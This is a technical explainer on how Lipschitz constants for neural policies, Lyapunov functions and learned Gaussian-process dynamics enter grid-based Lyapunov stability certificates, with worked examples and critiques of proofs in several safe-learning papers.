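# Lipschitz constant bounds for neural policies and dynamics in Lyapunov certification

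## Lyapunov certificates, Lipschitz constants and neural policies

A Lyapunov certificate is a mathematical proof that a controlled system, such as a motor balancing a pole, stays inside a known set of states and settles at a chosen resting point. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892. The proof uses a function of the state that behaves like stored energy. If its value decreases at every step, the system must come to rest. For simple systems, an engineer can often prove this decrease with algebra, but algebra is rarely enough for a neural network controller or a machine whose laws of motion are partly unknown. Many methods therefore check the decrease at finitely many states and use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to extend the result to the states in between.

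### Systems, policies and the decrease condition

A discrete-time system moves in steps. Its state x is a list of numbers (for a pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity), and the next state x' depends on the current state and on a control input u, such as a motor torque:

x' = f(x, u)

A policy π maps the state x to the input u = π(x). Substituting this input into the dynamics f gives the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)). An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop maps to itself. We can always shift coordinates to place it at the origin, so that f(0, π(0)) = 0.

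A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy the decrease condition

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

at every state in the region except the equilibrium. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collect the discrete-time theorems that follow from this condition. The basic one concerns a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If v is continuous and the decrease condition holds there, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close and converge to it.

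Deciding where a robot may safely go requires a more precise criterion than "close enough", and level sets provide one. The level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c, so a larger c gives a larger set. A region of attraction is a set of states such that a system starting in the set stays in it and converges to the equilibrium. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from the theorem that V(c) is a region of attraction if the decrease condition holds throughout V(c), except at the equilibrium.

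The proof assumes that V(c) is closed and bounded and that v and the closed-loop dynamics are continuous. Because v decreases at each step, a trajectory that starts in V(c) stays there, and because v cannot go below zero, its values approach a limit. Suppose this limit were a positive number a. The states in V(c) with v(x) ≥ a form a closed, bounded set that excludes the equilibrium, so the decrease in v per step has a minimum γ > 0 on this set. The trajectory would then lose at least γ at every step and pass below a after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and since v is zero only at the equilibrium, the trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

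As a one-dimensional example of the theorem, let x' = x + u with the policy u = x³ − x, so the closed loop is x' = x³, and take v(x) = x². After one step v equals x⁶, which is smaller than x² exactly when 0 < |x| < 1, so every level set V(c) with c < 1 is a region of attraction. Starting from x = 0.9, the state goes to 0.73, 0.39 and 0.06, while from x = 1.1 it goes to 1.33, then 2.36, and diverges.

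Computer programs usually check the decrease condition on a box, but a level set may extend outside it. In discrete time the state can jump, so a successor could have a low value of v and still land outside the box, where the condition has not been checked. To prevent this, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on software that computes guaranteed bounds for neural networks, also require that from every state in the part of the level set inside the box, the next state lies in the box. Level sets can also split into separate pieces, and *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) gives a valid Lyapunov function for a linear system in the plane where this happens to every level set. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the gradient of v vanishes only at the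 origin.

A certified level set is normally smaller than the true region of attraction. If v is quadratic, for instance, its level sets are ellipsoids, but the true region may have a different shape. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, train a network as the Lyapunov function to reduce this mismatch. Their estimate may be smaller than the true region, but it must never include an unsafe state.

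### Lipschitz constants

A function h has Lipschitz constant L on a domain if

‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of points x and y in that domain. The double bars denote a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector. For the line h(x) = 3x + 1, the constant is 3, the slope. If 3 works then so does 5, and Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, state explicitly that L need not be the smallest such number. Any valid upper bound will do in a proof, though a smaller one proves more.

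The value of a Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. The 1-norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, while the 2-norm is ordinary straight-line length. For the policy π(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, moving one unit in the 1-norm changes the output by at most 1, so the 1-norm constant is 1. Moving one unit in the 2-norm along the diagonal changes the output by √2 ≈ 1.41, which is the 2-norm constant. The 1-norm constant can also be the larger of the two. The map x ↦ (x, x), which copies one number into two outputs, has constant 2 in the 1-norm and √2 in the 2-norm. Multiplying the 2-norm constant of a map with m outputs by √m always gives a valid 1-norm constant. This matters in practice because Berkenkamp and colleagues state their assumptions in the 1-norm, whereas much of the work on neural networks uses the 2-norm.

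*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states that the smallest Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm of a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain equals the greatest length of its gradient. The survey also gives two rules for bounding the constant of a system with several parts. The constant of a composition, where one function is applied to the output of another, is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants.

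A global Lipschitz constant holds on the whole domain, while a local one holds only on a stated subset. For example, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 2. Its global constant is 2. Its local constant is 0 on the interval from 0 to 0.4 and 2 on any interval that extends beyond 0.5.

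The closed loop x³ from the example above has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, because its slope 3x² grows without limit. On the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, however, it has the constant 2.43. Bof and colleagues note that a function that is Lipschitz near every point is Lipschitz on every closed, bounded set. A constant therefore usually exists on a bounded region of states, and the practical difficulty is to find one that is both valid and small.

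### Neural networks and Gaussian processes

A feed-forward neural network alternates two simple operations. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, usually adds a fixed vector, and then applies an activation function such as ReLU to every entry:

y_k = φ(W_k y_{k−1} + b_k)

Here y₀ is the state and, for a policy, the last layer gives the control input, often without an activation. The Lipschitz constant of multiplication by a matrix, in the 2-norm, is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The activations ReLU and tanh have constant 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the smallest constant for the sigmoid is 1/4 and point out that earlier literature had reported 1. The older figure is still a valid bound, but it is four times larger than necessary, and a bound for a network with many sigmoid layers would include that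 factor once for each of them.

An ordinary feed-forward policy with these activations is therefore always Lipschitz. Finding a tight bound for the whole network remains hard, because the layers interact and rarely all stretch the same direction at once. Luo and colleagues report, however, that self-attention, the core operation in transformer networks, has finite local Lipschitz constants on bounded sets of inputs but no global one, since the bound grows with the size of the input.

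The dynamics may be only partly known. An engineer's physical model of a machine may leave out friction or flexing, which must then be learned from measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the dynamics as a known model plus an unknown error, and learn the error from data with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, with a kernel that sets how strongly its values at two points are correlated. Given noisy measurements, the process returns a mean μ, which is the best estimate of the function at any chosen point, and a covariance, which describes how uncertain that estimate is.

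For example, suppose a Gaussian process models the function with prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and correlation exp(−d²/2) between points at distance d. If a single measurement at the origin, with noise variance 0.01, gives the value 1, the posterior there has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10. Three units away, the posterior mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is very near 1, so the measurement has almost no effect there.

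For a safety proof an error bar at one point is not enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)‖₁ ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u)

for all states and inputs, and after any number n of measurements. The number σ_n condenses the covariance into one figure, and β_n is a scaling factor that makes the band wide enough. Theory offers formulas for such factors, but Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that they typically contain quantities nobody knows in practice, so that users mostly choose the factor by rule of thumb. A certificate that uses a Gaussian process thus holds with high probability at best, and only if the band really does contain the true dynamics.

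### Finitely many checks and a continuum of states

Even with exact knowledge of f, a gap would remain. The decrease condition concerns every state in a level set, and there are infinitely many. A computer can evaluate the one-step change

Δv(x) = v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x)

at a million states and find it negative at each. Without further assumptions, Δv could still be positive in a narrow spike between two of them. The same difficulty runs through the whole field of verification from data. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, sort the available remedies into statistical guarantees, guarantees from special structure in the system, and guarantees from Lipschitz continuity.

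A Lipschitz constant limits how fast Δv can increase away from a checked state. In the example with x' = x³, Δv(x) = x⁶ − x², which has Lipschitz constant 1.75 on the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. At x = 0.5 its value is about −0.234, so it stays negative within a distance of 0.234 / 1.75 ≈ 0.13. This one evaluation therefore proves the decrease condition for all states between 0.37 and 0.63. A few more checks cover most of the interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem for a whole grid of states.

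The method fails near the equilibrium whatever the Lipschitz constant, because Δv shrinks to zero there while the spacing of a fixed grid stays the same. Hsieh and colleagues exclude a small ball around the origin from the check.

Suppose the engineer can only establish a bound of 17.5, ten times too large. The evaluation at 0.5 then covers a distance of 0.013, and the grid needs ten times as many points in one dimension, a hundred times as many in two, and a million times as many in six. The proof would still be correct, but it would take too much computation to run, and a grid small enough to run would certify nothing. Even small problems can require many samples. Hsieh and colleagues cite an earlier method that took 9 million evenly spaced samples to prove the stability of the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with two state variables (in continuous time, where the condition concerns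 the rate of change of v). Their own method samples densely only where the proof requires it, and it needed a few thousand samples for systems with two and three state variables.

Underestimating the constant is worse than overestimating it, because it can produce a false certificate. If the engineer wrongly takes the constant to be 0.1, the evaluation at 0.5 appears to cover every state up to 2.8, including 1.1, from which the state diverges. The certificate is then false even though the arithmetic is correct and every check has passed.

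The same asymmetry appears when the Lipschitz constant measures the error of a learned model. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which the model errs by at most 0.116 at its training points, no state is more than 0.363 from such a point, and the error has Lipschitz constant 0.192. The error anywhere in the domain is then at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 ≈ 0.186. Overestimating the constant as 1 gives 0.479, which is still a valid bound but would make a planner keep needlessly far from obstacles. Underestimating it as 0.1 gives 0.152, which the real error could exceed.

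The easiest way to estimate a Lipschitz constant is to sample many pairs of points, compute the slope between each pair, and keep the largest. This can underestimate the constant, which is the dangerous direction for certification. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests this method for the closed-loop dynamics when certifying a control barrier function, a relative of the Lyapunov function that proves safety without convergence, and notes that the result is a lower bound. For the function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, if every sampled point fell below 0.5, the estimate would be 0, while the true constant is 2. *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis* (2026) uses sampled local constants because a global constant, though safe, would in general be overly conservative, and notes that its condition then holds only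 empirically.

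## How Lipschitz constants enter the grid check in Gaussian-process safe exploration

In a real certification problem, unlike the one-dimensional example x' = x³, the engineer does not know the dynamics exactly and has no formula for Δv that would give its Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore derive a constant for Δv from the constants of the dynamics, the policy and the Lyapunov function, and add an allowance for the learned model's error. They study safe exploration, in which a robot starts with a policy that is stable only near the equilibrium, collects data only where it can still recover, and uses the data to improve both its model and its policy.

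### The assumptions and the confidence interval

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the known part h and the unknown part g of the dynamics f have Lipschitz constants in the 1-norm, which add up to L_f. They also assume that every policy the algorithm may choose has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_π. The Lyapunov function v is continuously differentiable on a closed, bounded region, so it has a Lipschitz constant L_v there. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if f could jump, a measurement at one state would provide no information about nearby states, and a slight change of policy could change the behaviour completely.

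The other main assumption is the error band described earlier, which puts the true next state within β_n σ_n of the model's prediction μ_n. The decrease condition, however, concerns the value of v at the next state, and L_v converts one kind of error into the other. If two states are at most βσ apart, their values of v differ by at most L_v βσ. After n measurements the value v(f(x, u)) therefore lies in the interval

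v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v β σ(x, u)

With L_v = 2, β = 2 and σ = 0.01, the interval extends 0.04 to each side of the predicted value. The algorithm intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so the upper end of the intersection, u_n(x, u), can fall as data arrive but never rise.

### From the grid points to all states

Let τ be the grid spacing, so that every state has a grid point within 1-norm distance τ. Theorem 2 of Berkenkamp and colleagues replaces the decrease condition by a stricter one,

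u_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, with L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

If this holds at every grid point in the level set V(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ the ordinary decrease condition holds at every state in V(c), and V(c) is a region of attraction. The required margin L_Δv τ accounts for the states between grid points.

The proof compares an arbitrary state x with its nearest grid point y. The one-step change of v at x is v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x), and the same expression with y gives the change at the grid point. By the triangle inequality, the two changes differ by at most

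|v(f(x, π(x))) − v(f(y, π(y)))| + |v(x) − v(y)|

The term on the right is the difference in v between the two current states. These states are at most τ apart, so the difference is at most L_v τ, which gives the final L_v term in the formula.

The term on the left is the difference between the values of v at the two next states. It is at most L_v times the distance between those states, which is at most L_f times the distance between the inputs of f, (x, π(x)) and (y, π(y)). In the 1-norm, the distance between these inputs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the control inputs, or at most τ + L_π τ. The term on the left is therefore at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ, and adding L_v τ gives L_Δv τ.

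The model error enters last. At the grid point, the true value of v after one step is at most u_n(y, π(y)). Hence

Δv(x) ≤ u_n(y, π(y)) − v(y) + L_Δv τ < 0

The check thus includes an allowance for model uncertainty, L_v βσ, which shrinks as the robot collects data, and an allowance for the grid, L_Δv τ, which only a finer grid or a smaller Lipschitz constant reduces. Even with a perfect model of the dynamics, the check would fail if the bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant were too large.

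The factor L_π + 1 comes from the choice of norm. In the 2-norm, the distance between the pairs would be at most √(1 + L_π²) τ. For L_π = 3, this gives a factor of 3.16 instead of 4. For large L_π, the relative difference is negligible.

Each triangle inequality and each product can loosen the bound, as the earlier example shows. There f(x, u) = x + u, π(x) = x³ − x and v(x) = x² on the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, so L_f = 1, L_π = 1.43 and L_v = 1.8. The composed constant is 1.8 × 2.43 + 1.8 ≈ 6.17, while the true Lipschitz constant of Δv is about 1.75. Most of the gap comes from the last step, which adds the slopes of v at the next state and v at the current state, although at the end of the interval the two rise together and largely cancel in the difference. With a grid spacing above about 0.062, the check certifies nothing in this example, because v never falls by more than 0.385 in one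 step.

Read literally, the theorem also has a small gap at the edge of the level set. The grid point nearest to a state in V(c) may lie outside V(c), where the theorem requires no check. For a very small c, the level set may contain no grid point other than the equilibrium, which the paper's definition of V(c) excludes. The condition then holds because there is nothing to check, even for the unstable system x' = 2x. Checking all grid points where v is at most c + L_v τ closes the gap, because the grid point nearest to any state in V(c) satisfies this bound.

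### What a loose policy bound costs

Suppose L_v = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 3. Then L_Δv = 2 × 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 14. If the engineer can only prove L_π ≤ 60 for the same network, the constant becomes 2 × 1.5 × 61 + 2 = 185, of which 2 × 1.5 × 60 = 180 comes from the bound on L_π.

If the upper bound u_n lies 0.07 below v(x) at the grid points, the margin L_Δv τ must stay below 0.07. The spacing must then be below 0.005 with the good bound and below about 0.00038 with the poor one. The poor bound therefore needs a grid 13.2 times finer along every coordinate, with about 175 times as many points in two dimensions and about 30,000 times as many in four. The table gives the totals for states whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, with each grid point at the centre of a square or hypercubic cell.

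| | L_π = 3 | L_π ≤ 60 |
|---|---|---|
| L_Δv | 14 | 185 |
| Spacing τ for a decrease of 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.00038 |
| Grid points, two dimensions | 160,000 | 28 million |
| Grid points, four dimensions | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Margin if τ stays at 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.925 |

In two dimensions, the poor bound makes an otherwise quick computation slow. In four dimensions, even the good bound requires 400 billion evaluations of a Gaussian process, so a uniform grid is impractical with either bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the number of evaluations grows with dimension and suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems. They also note that the computation need not run in real time, since the robot can keep using an already certified policy indefinitely.

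Keeping the coarse grid with the poor bound would require a decrease of 0.925 at every point. Only 0.07 is available, so no point would pass, even though the policy, the system and the true region of attraction are unchanged.

### Why the check fails near the equilibrium

No choice of constants lets the check succeed everywhere. The value of v after one step cannot be negative, so v can fall by at most v(x). A grid point can therefore pass only if v(x) exceeds the margin L_Δv τ. Since v is zero at the equilibrium, v(x) is at most L_v ‖x‖₁, and every grid point with

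‖x‖₁ ≤ τ L_Δv / L_v = (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1) τ

must fail. This radius is 7τ in the example with L_π = 3 and 92.5τ with the bound of 60. At a spacing of 0.005 the two radii are 0.035 and 0.46, and the larger one reaches almost halfway to the edge of the domain.

These radii are only lower limits, and for a smooth v the check usually fails over a much larger region. A differentiable function with a minimum at the equilibrium is flat there, so v(x) is far smaller than L_v ‖x‖₁ at nearby states. In the example with v(x) = x² and L_Δv ≈ 6.17, a spacing of 0.005 gives a margin of 0.031. The formula shows only that the check fails within 0.017 of the equilibrium, but it actually fails up to 0.176. For a quadratic v, the radius shrinks with the square root of τ, so halving the radius requires a grid four times as fine in each direction.

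Berkenkamp and colleagues handle the neighbourhood of the equilibrium by assumption. They suppose that the engineer already has an initial policy π₀ that makes the equilibrium stable within some small set of states, for example a policy designed with the known model h, which is usually accurate there. Each of these states, paired with the input that π₀ chooses, goes into an initial safe set S₀. For the pairs in S₀ the algorithm does not start from an unlimited confidence interval for v(f(x, u)). It starts from

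(−∞, v(x) − L_Δv τ)

so that these pairs pass the grid check before the robot has collected any data.

The initial interval cannot be right close to the equilibrium. With a margin of 0.07 and a state where v(x) = 0.05, it contains only numbers below −0.02, but it is supposed to contain the value of v at the next state, which is never negative. The paper states that the intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, but for such a state the probability is zero. Once the Gaussian process has learned the dynamics well, its own interval will lie around the true value, so the intersection of the two intervals will be empty and u_n will be undefined. At states with larger v, the initial interval can hold, but only if π₀ achieves the full margin there, and the paper's appendix expressly allows initial policies that are safe without doing so.

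The assumption is reasonable, and a sound argument can use it if it is kept separate from the confidence intervals. Let V(c₀) be a small level set from which π₀ is known to bring the system to the equilibrium, and let the grid check cover the rest of V(c). Every trajectory that starts in V(c) then reaches V(c₀) after finitely many steps, and the controller switches permanently to π₀. This requires V(c₀) to contain every state that fails the check. Besides adding computation, a loose policy bound therefore means that, at a fixed grid spacing, the engineer must know in advance that a much larger set is safe.

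The exemption applies only to π₀. A retrained network will generally choose other inputs near the equilibrium, and neither the grid check nor the assumption about π₀ covers them. The documentation of the published code, *safe learning.Lyapunov*, describes the initial set as an array of states that are safe a priori, with no record of the inputs that make them safe. Unless the controller switches back to π₀ or the engineer separately analyses the new policy near the equilibrium, the grid check shows only that v keeps falling until the state enters a small region around the equilibrium, not that the state converges to it.

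### Which states and inputs the robot may try

The Lipschitz constants also control exploration. To learn, the robot must sometimes apply inputs that differ from its current policy's, and some of these could carry it out of the region of attraction. In the theoretical version of Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm, the robot explores outward from state-input pairs already known to be safe, starting with S₀.

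Let z = (x, u) be a known safe pair and z' a new one on the grid. The algorithm may try z' if its state lies in the current level set V(c_n) and

u_n(z) + L_v L_f ‖z − z'‖₁ ≤ c_n

Moving from z to z' changes the next state by at most L_f times the distance between them, so it changes v there by at most L_v L_f times that distance. The inequality in equation 5 of the paper therefore guarantees that the robot lands inside V(c_n), from where the current policy can bring it back. If c_n = 0.5, u_n(z) = 0.3 and L_v L_f = 3, the robot may try any state-input pair within 0.067 of z whose state is in V(c_n). If the engineer could only prove a bound on L_f that is ten times larger, the distance would be 0.0067. The policy's Lipschitz constant does not appear in the inequality because the robot picks the input directly, but it still affects which pairs are allowed through the size of V(c_n).

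To enlarge V(c_n), the algorithm needs more pairs that satisfy the strict decrease condition. Equation 4 of the paper extends the condition from z to z' if

u_n(z) − v(x) + L_Δv ‖z − z'‖₁ < −L_Δv τ

The right side is the familiar margin, and the extra term on the left accounts for the move from z to z'. Suppose that L_Δv = 14, τ = 0.005, and v is certain to fall by 0.10 at z. The margin is 14 × 0.005 = 0.07, and the remaining 0.03 covers a distance of 0.03 / 14 ≈ 0.002. Neighbouring states on a two-dimensional grid with this τ are 0.005 apart, so the certificate does not extend even to the next state.

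The constant on the left is larger than the argument needs. When state and input vary freely, with no policy linking them, v(f(x, u)) − v(x) changes by at most L_v L_f + L_v per unit of distance. In the example this is 5, so the remaining 0.03 would cover a distance of 0.006 and reach the neighbour. With the policy bound of 60, L_Δv is 185, but 5 would still be enough. The margin on the right must keep the full L_Δv because it covers the states between grid points under a particular policy.

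Among the pairs it may try, the algorithm measures the one with the widest confidence interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after finitely many measurements, it explores at least as much as an idealized competitor that can learn v(f(x, u)) to within a chosen error ε wherever it is safe to measure. The number of measurements grows with L_v², because a steeper v turns the same model error into a wider interval. (The theorem in the main text has L_v² in the denominator, but the derivation in the appendix puts it in the numerator.)

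This guarantee is only relative to a competitor that uses the same Lipschitz constants as the algorithm and must satisfy the same two inequalities. If the constants are too large, both stop early, and the result still qualifies as full exploration under the theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees that the algorithm uses its constants well, however loose they are.

### The 2017 pendulum experiment

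Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose state consists of its angle and angular velocity. The motor torque is limited, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum must fall. The known model h is a linear approximation that underestimates the mass and omits friction. An initial policy computed from this model applies too little torque and has a small region of attraction. A Gaussian process learns the error in h. The new policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each.

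The training objective combines the long-term cost with a penalty proportional to

u_n(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ

Since L_Δv contains the policy's Lipschitz constant, the penalty also discourages steep policies. After each update, the program looks for the largest level set in which all grid points pass the strict check. To decide which state-action pairs the robot may try, it uses the confidence intervals directly, without the Lipschitz extension of equations 4 and 5. This removes the exploration guarantee but does not weaken the safety argument, because u_n(x, u) ≤ c_n already ensures that the next state lies in V(c_n).

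After 50 data points, the estimated region of attraction had grown well beyond the initial safe set and lay inside the true region for the new policy. The pendulum did not fall during learning, and the final policy performed much better than the initial one.

The theoretical formula for β_n gives very wide intervals, so the experiment fixes β at 2, which weakens the theorem's guarantee. According to the paper, this choice gives high confidence at each state separately but not at all states jointly. For a single Gaussian output, two standard deviations contain the true value about 95% of the time, so on a grid of 160,000 states, about 7,000 true values would be expected to lie outside their bands. The certificate may well be correct, because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated and a value outside its band need not violate the decrease condition, but the 1 − δ guarantee in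 Theorem 2 no longer applies to it.

In the experiment, the program computes a conservative Lipschitz bound for the policy from the network's weights, which keeps the proof valid but enlarges the margin. For v, it replaces the global constant with local ones, which according to the paper greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantees. The guarantees are unaffected only if each local constant is valid wherever the proof uses it, and the proof uses L_v around the next state as well as the current one. The documentation in *safe learning.Lyapunov* describes a function that returns the local constant "at a given state".

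The paper prints no values for L_π, L_Δv or τ, so a reader cannot work out how much of the gap between the certified and the true region is due to the Lipschitz bounds. A related notebook, *inverted pendulum*, uses the continuous-time form of the check with a spacing of 0.002 on an axis from −0.5 to 0.5, or 500 steps along one coordinate. According to the notebook, the theoretical Lipschitz constant is conservative and forces a very fine grid, so "one may be tempted to pick larger values". The proof still holds with a larger spacing if the margin grows in proportion, although fewer states will then pass. If the margin stays the same, the proof no longer covers the states between the grid points.

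### The 2018 Lyapunov neural network

Richards and colleagues keep the same margin but use the neural network for the Lyapunov function instead. Their pendulum has known dynamics and a linear policy with limited torque. The Lyapunov function is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a network with three layers of 64 tanh units. The layers have no bias terms, and their weight matrices are structured so that φ maps only the equilibrium to zero. This makes v positive everywhere else, regardless of training.

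With a fixed policy, f and π don't need separate bounds. If the closed loop has constant L_cl, the composed constant is L_v (L_cl + 1). The difficulty is then bounding L_v, which multiplies the whole expression and changes each time the network is trained. If φ has constant L_φ in the 2-norm, then v has constant 2ML_φ on any set where the length of φ(x) is at most M. With 64 outputs between −1 and 1, M is at most 8 on the whole domain, which gives 16L_φ. On the level set V(1), which training tries to match to the true region of attraction, M is 1 and the constant is 2L_φ. For comparisons inside the level set, the bound is therefore eight times smaller, without any reduction in L_φ.

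Training repeatedly certifies a level set, simulates states just outside it, and retrains the network to expand the level set towards the states that return. After 18 updates, the certified level set covered most of the true region, which Richards and colleagues estimated by simulating every state on a grid. It covered more than the level sets of a quadratic function and a sixth-degree polynomial. The comparison with the polynomial is somewhat uneven, because the method that produced it could not account for the torque limit.

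Each certification checks whether Δv(x) < −L_Δv τ at the grid points, in increasing order of v. It therefore starts next to the equilibrium, where the check must fail. Richards and colleagues observe that the decrease condition tends to fail near the origin during training, so they use a very large penalty (λ = 1000) and give extra weight to states where v is small. These measures can make Δv negative near the equilibrium, but they cannot push it below −v(x), so they cannot produce the required margin there. The paper describes no exemption for these states.

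The paper also reports neither the grid spacing nor the value of L_Δv. It refers to the standard way of computing a Lipschitz constant from a network's weights and mentions that the constant can be used as a regularizer in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a neural Lyapunov function can fit the shape of a region of attraction, but much weaker evidence that a grid check with a proven Lipschitz constant is computationally feasible for a network of this size.

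The paper does report a time step of 0.01 seconds, which suggests that using the composed constant could require a much finer grid. The state hardly moves and v hardly falls in so short a step, but the composed constant does not shrink with the step. For example, the system x' = 0.99x loses 1% of its state per step. With v(x) = |x|, the true change is Δv(x) = −0.01|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 0.01. The composed constant is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, about 200 times larger, because it adds the slopes of two terms that almost cancel. Certifying all states from |x| = 0.1 to 1 with the true constant would need a spacing τ just under 0.1. Neighbouring grid points on a line can lie 2τ apart, so 5 points on each side of the origin are enough. The composed constant needs τ of about 0.0005, or about 900 points on each side.

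## Where the Lipschitz constant of unknown dynamics comes from

The grid check and the exploration rule both use L_f, but f is what the robot is exploring to learn. The robot cannot measure the slopes of f first, because each measurement requires trying an input in some state, and without L_f it does not know which inputs and states are safe. For this reason, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reject data-based estimates of a Lipschitz constant when the safety constraint is hard. The engineer must therefore assume something about f before the first experiment.

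Berkenkamp and colleagues confine the assumption to the unknown part of the dynamics. Since f is the sum of a known model h and an unknown error g, L_f = L_h + L_g is a valid constant. L_h can be calculated from the model. For a linear model h(x, u) = Ax + Bu, for example, the 1-norm constant is the largest column sum of absolute values in the matrix [A B]. For L_g, they assume that g is smooth in a sense defined by the Gaussian process's kernel.

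### Deriving L_g from a norm bound

A kernel k defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains weighted sums g(z) = Σ α_i k(z, z_i), where z is a state-input pair, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j) over all pairs i and j. A function that varies a lot over short distances has a large norm. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the norm of g is at most a known number B_g.

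Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the step from this norm to a Lipschitz constant. Every function in the space satisfies

|g(z) − g(z')| ≤ ‖g‖_k d_k(z, z'), with d_k(z, z')² = k(z, z) + k(z', z') − 2k(z, z')

The norm is thus already a Lipschitz constant, but with distance measured by d_k, the kernel metric. To get a constant in the ordinary sense, we have to bound d_k by ordinary distance. The squared-exponential kernel is

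k(z, z') = s² exp(−r² / 2l²)

where r is the 2-norm distance between z and z', the signal deviation s sets the typical size of the function, and the lengthscale l sets how far apart two values can be and still be strongly correlated. Because 1 − e^(−a) is never more than a,

d_k² = 2s² (1 − exp(−r² / 2l²)) ≤ s² r² / l²

so L_g is at most B_g s / l. No smaller number works for every function with norm B_g, since some of them reach this slope. The constant also holds in the 1-norm, which is never smaller than the 2-norm. If g has q outputs, each with norm at most B_g, their constants add up to q B_g s / l.

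Suppose that only one component of the dynamics has an unknown error, with s = 0.1, l = 0.5 and B_g = 2. Then L_g = 0.4, and with L_h = 1.1 we get L_f = 1.5, the value that gave L_Δv = 14 in the earlier example. If we could justify only B_g = 10, we would have L_g = 2 and L_Δv = 26.8, and would need a grid almost twice as fine in each direction.

The derivation requires a sufficiently smooth kernel. Fiedler stresses that a Lipschitz kernel does not guarantee that the functions in its space are Lipschitz. The exponential kernel exp(−|z − z'|) is Lipschitz, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its space contains |z|^(3/4), whose slope is unbounded near zero.

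The 2017 paper takes L_g from a lemma in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016). The lemma assumes that the kernel is bounded and continuously differentiable, and gives L_g² as 2B_g times the largest value of the kernel times the largest value of its derivative. This is not enough, because one derivative bounds d_k² only by a multiple of the distance, and a Lipschitz constant requires a multiple of the squared distance. For the squared-exponential kernel with s = B_g = 1 and l = 0.1, the printed formula gives about 3.5, while the true worst case is 10. For the kernel exp(−|z − z'|^1.5), which meets the lemma's conditions, no finite constant covers all functions with norm 1. The lemma is easy to repair for smoother kernels, and the correct bound for the squared-exponential kernel is B_g s / l. A program that used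 the printed formula with a short lengthscale would leave too small a margin.

### Constants that hold with high probability

In their 2016 experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues drop the norm bound. They treat g as a random draw from the Gaussian process, set the width of the confidence band to two standard deviations, and use Lipschitz constants that hold with high probability for such draws.

*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) proves a formula for a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability for a function drawn from a Gaussian process. The function's derivative is also a Gaussian process, so a bound on the largest value of a Gaussian process can be applied to the derivative to bound the function's slope. For the squared-exponential kernel in one dimension, with standard deviation s and lengthscale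 l, the slope at any single point has standard deviation s / l. The Lipschitz constant must cover the steepest point in the whole domain, and for a failure probability of 1% the formula gives at least 32.6 s / l, rising to about 112 s / l on a domain ten lengthscales long.

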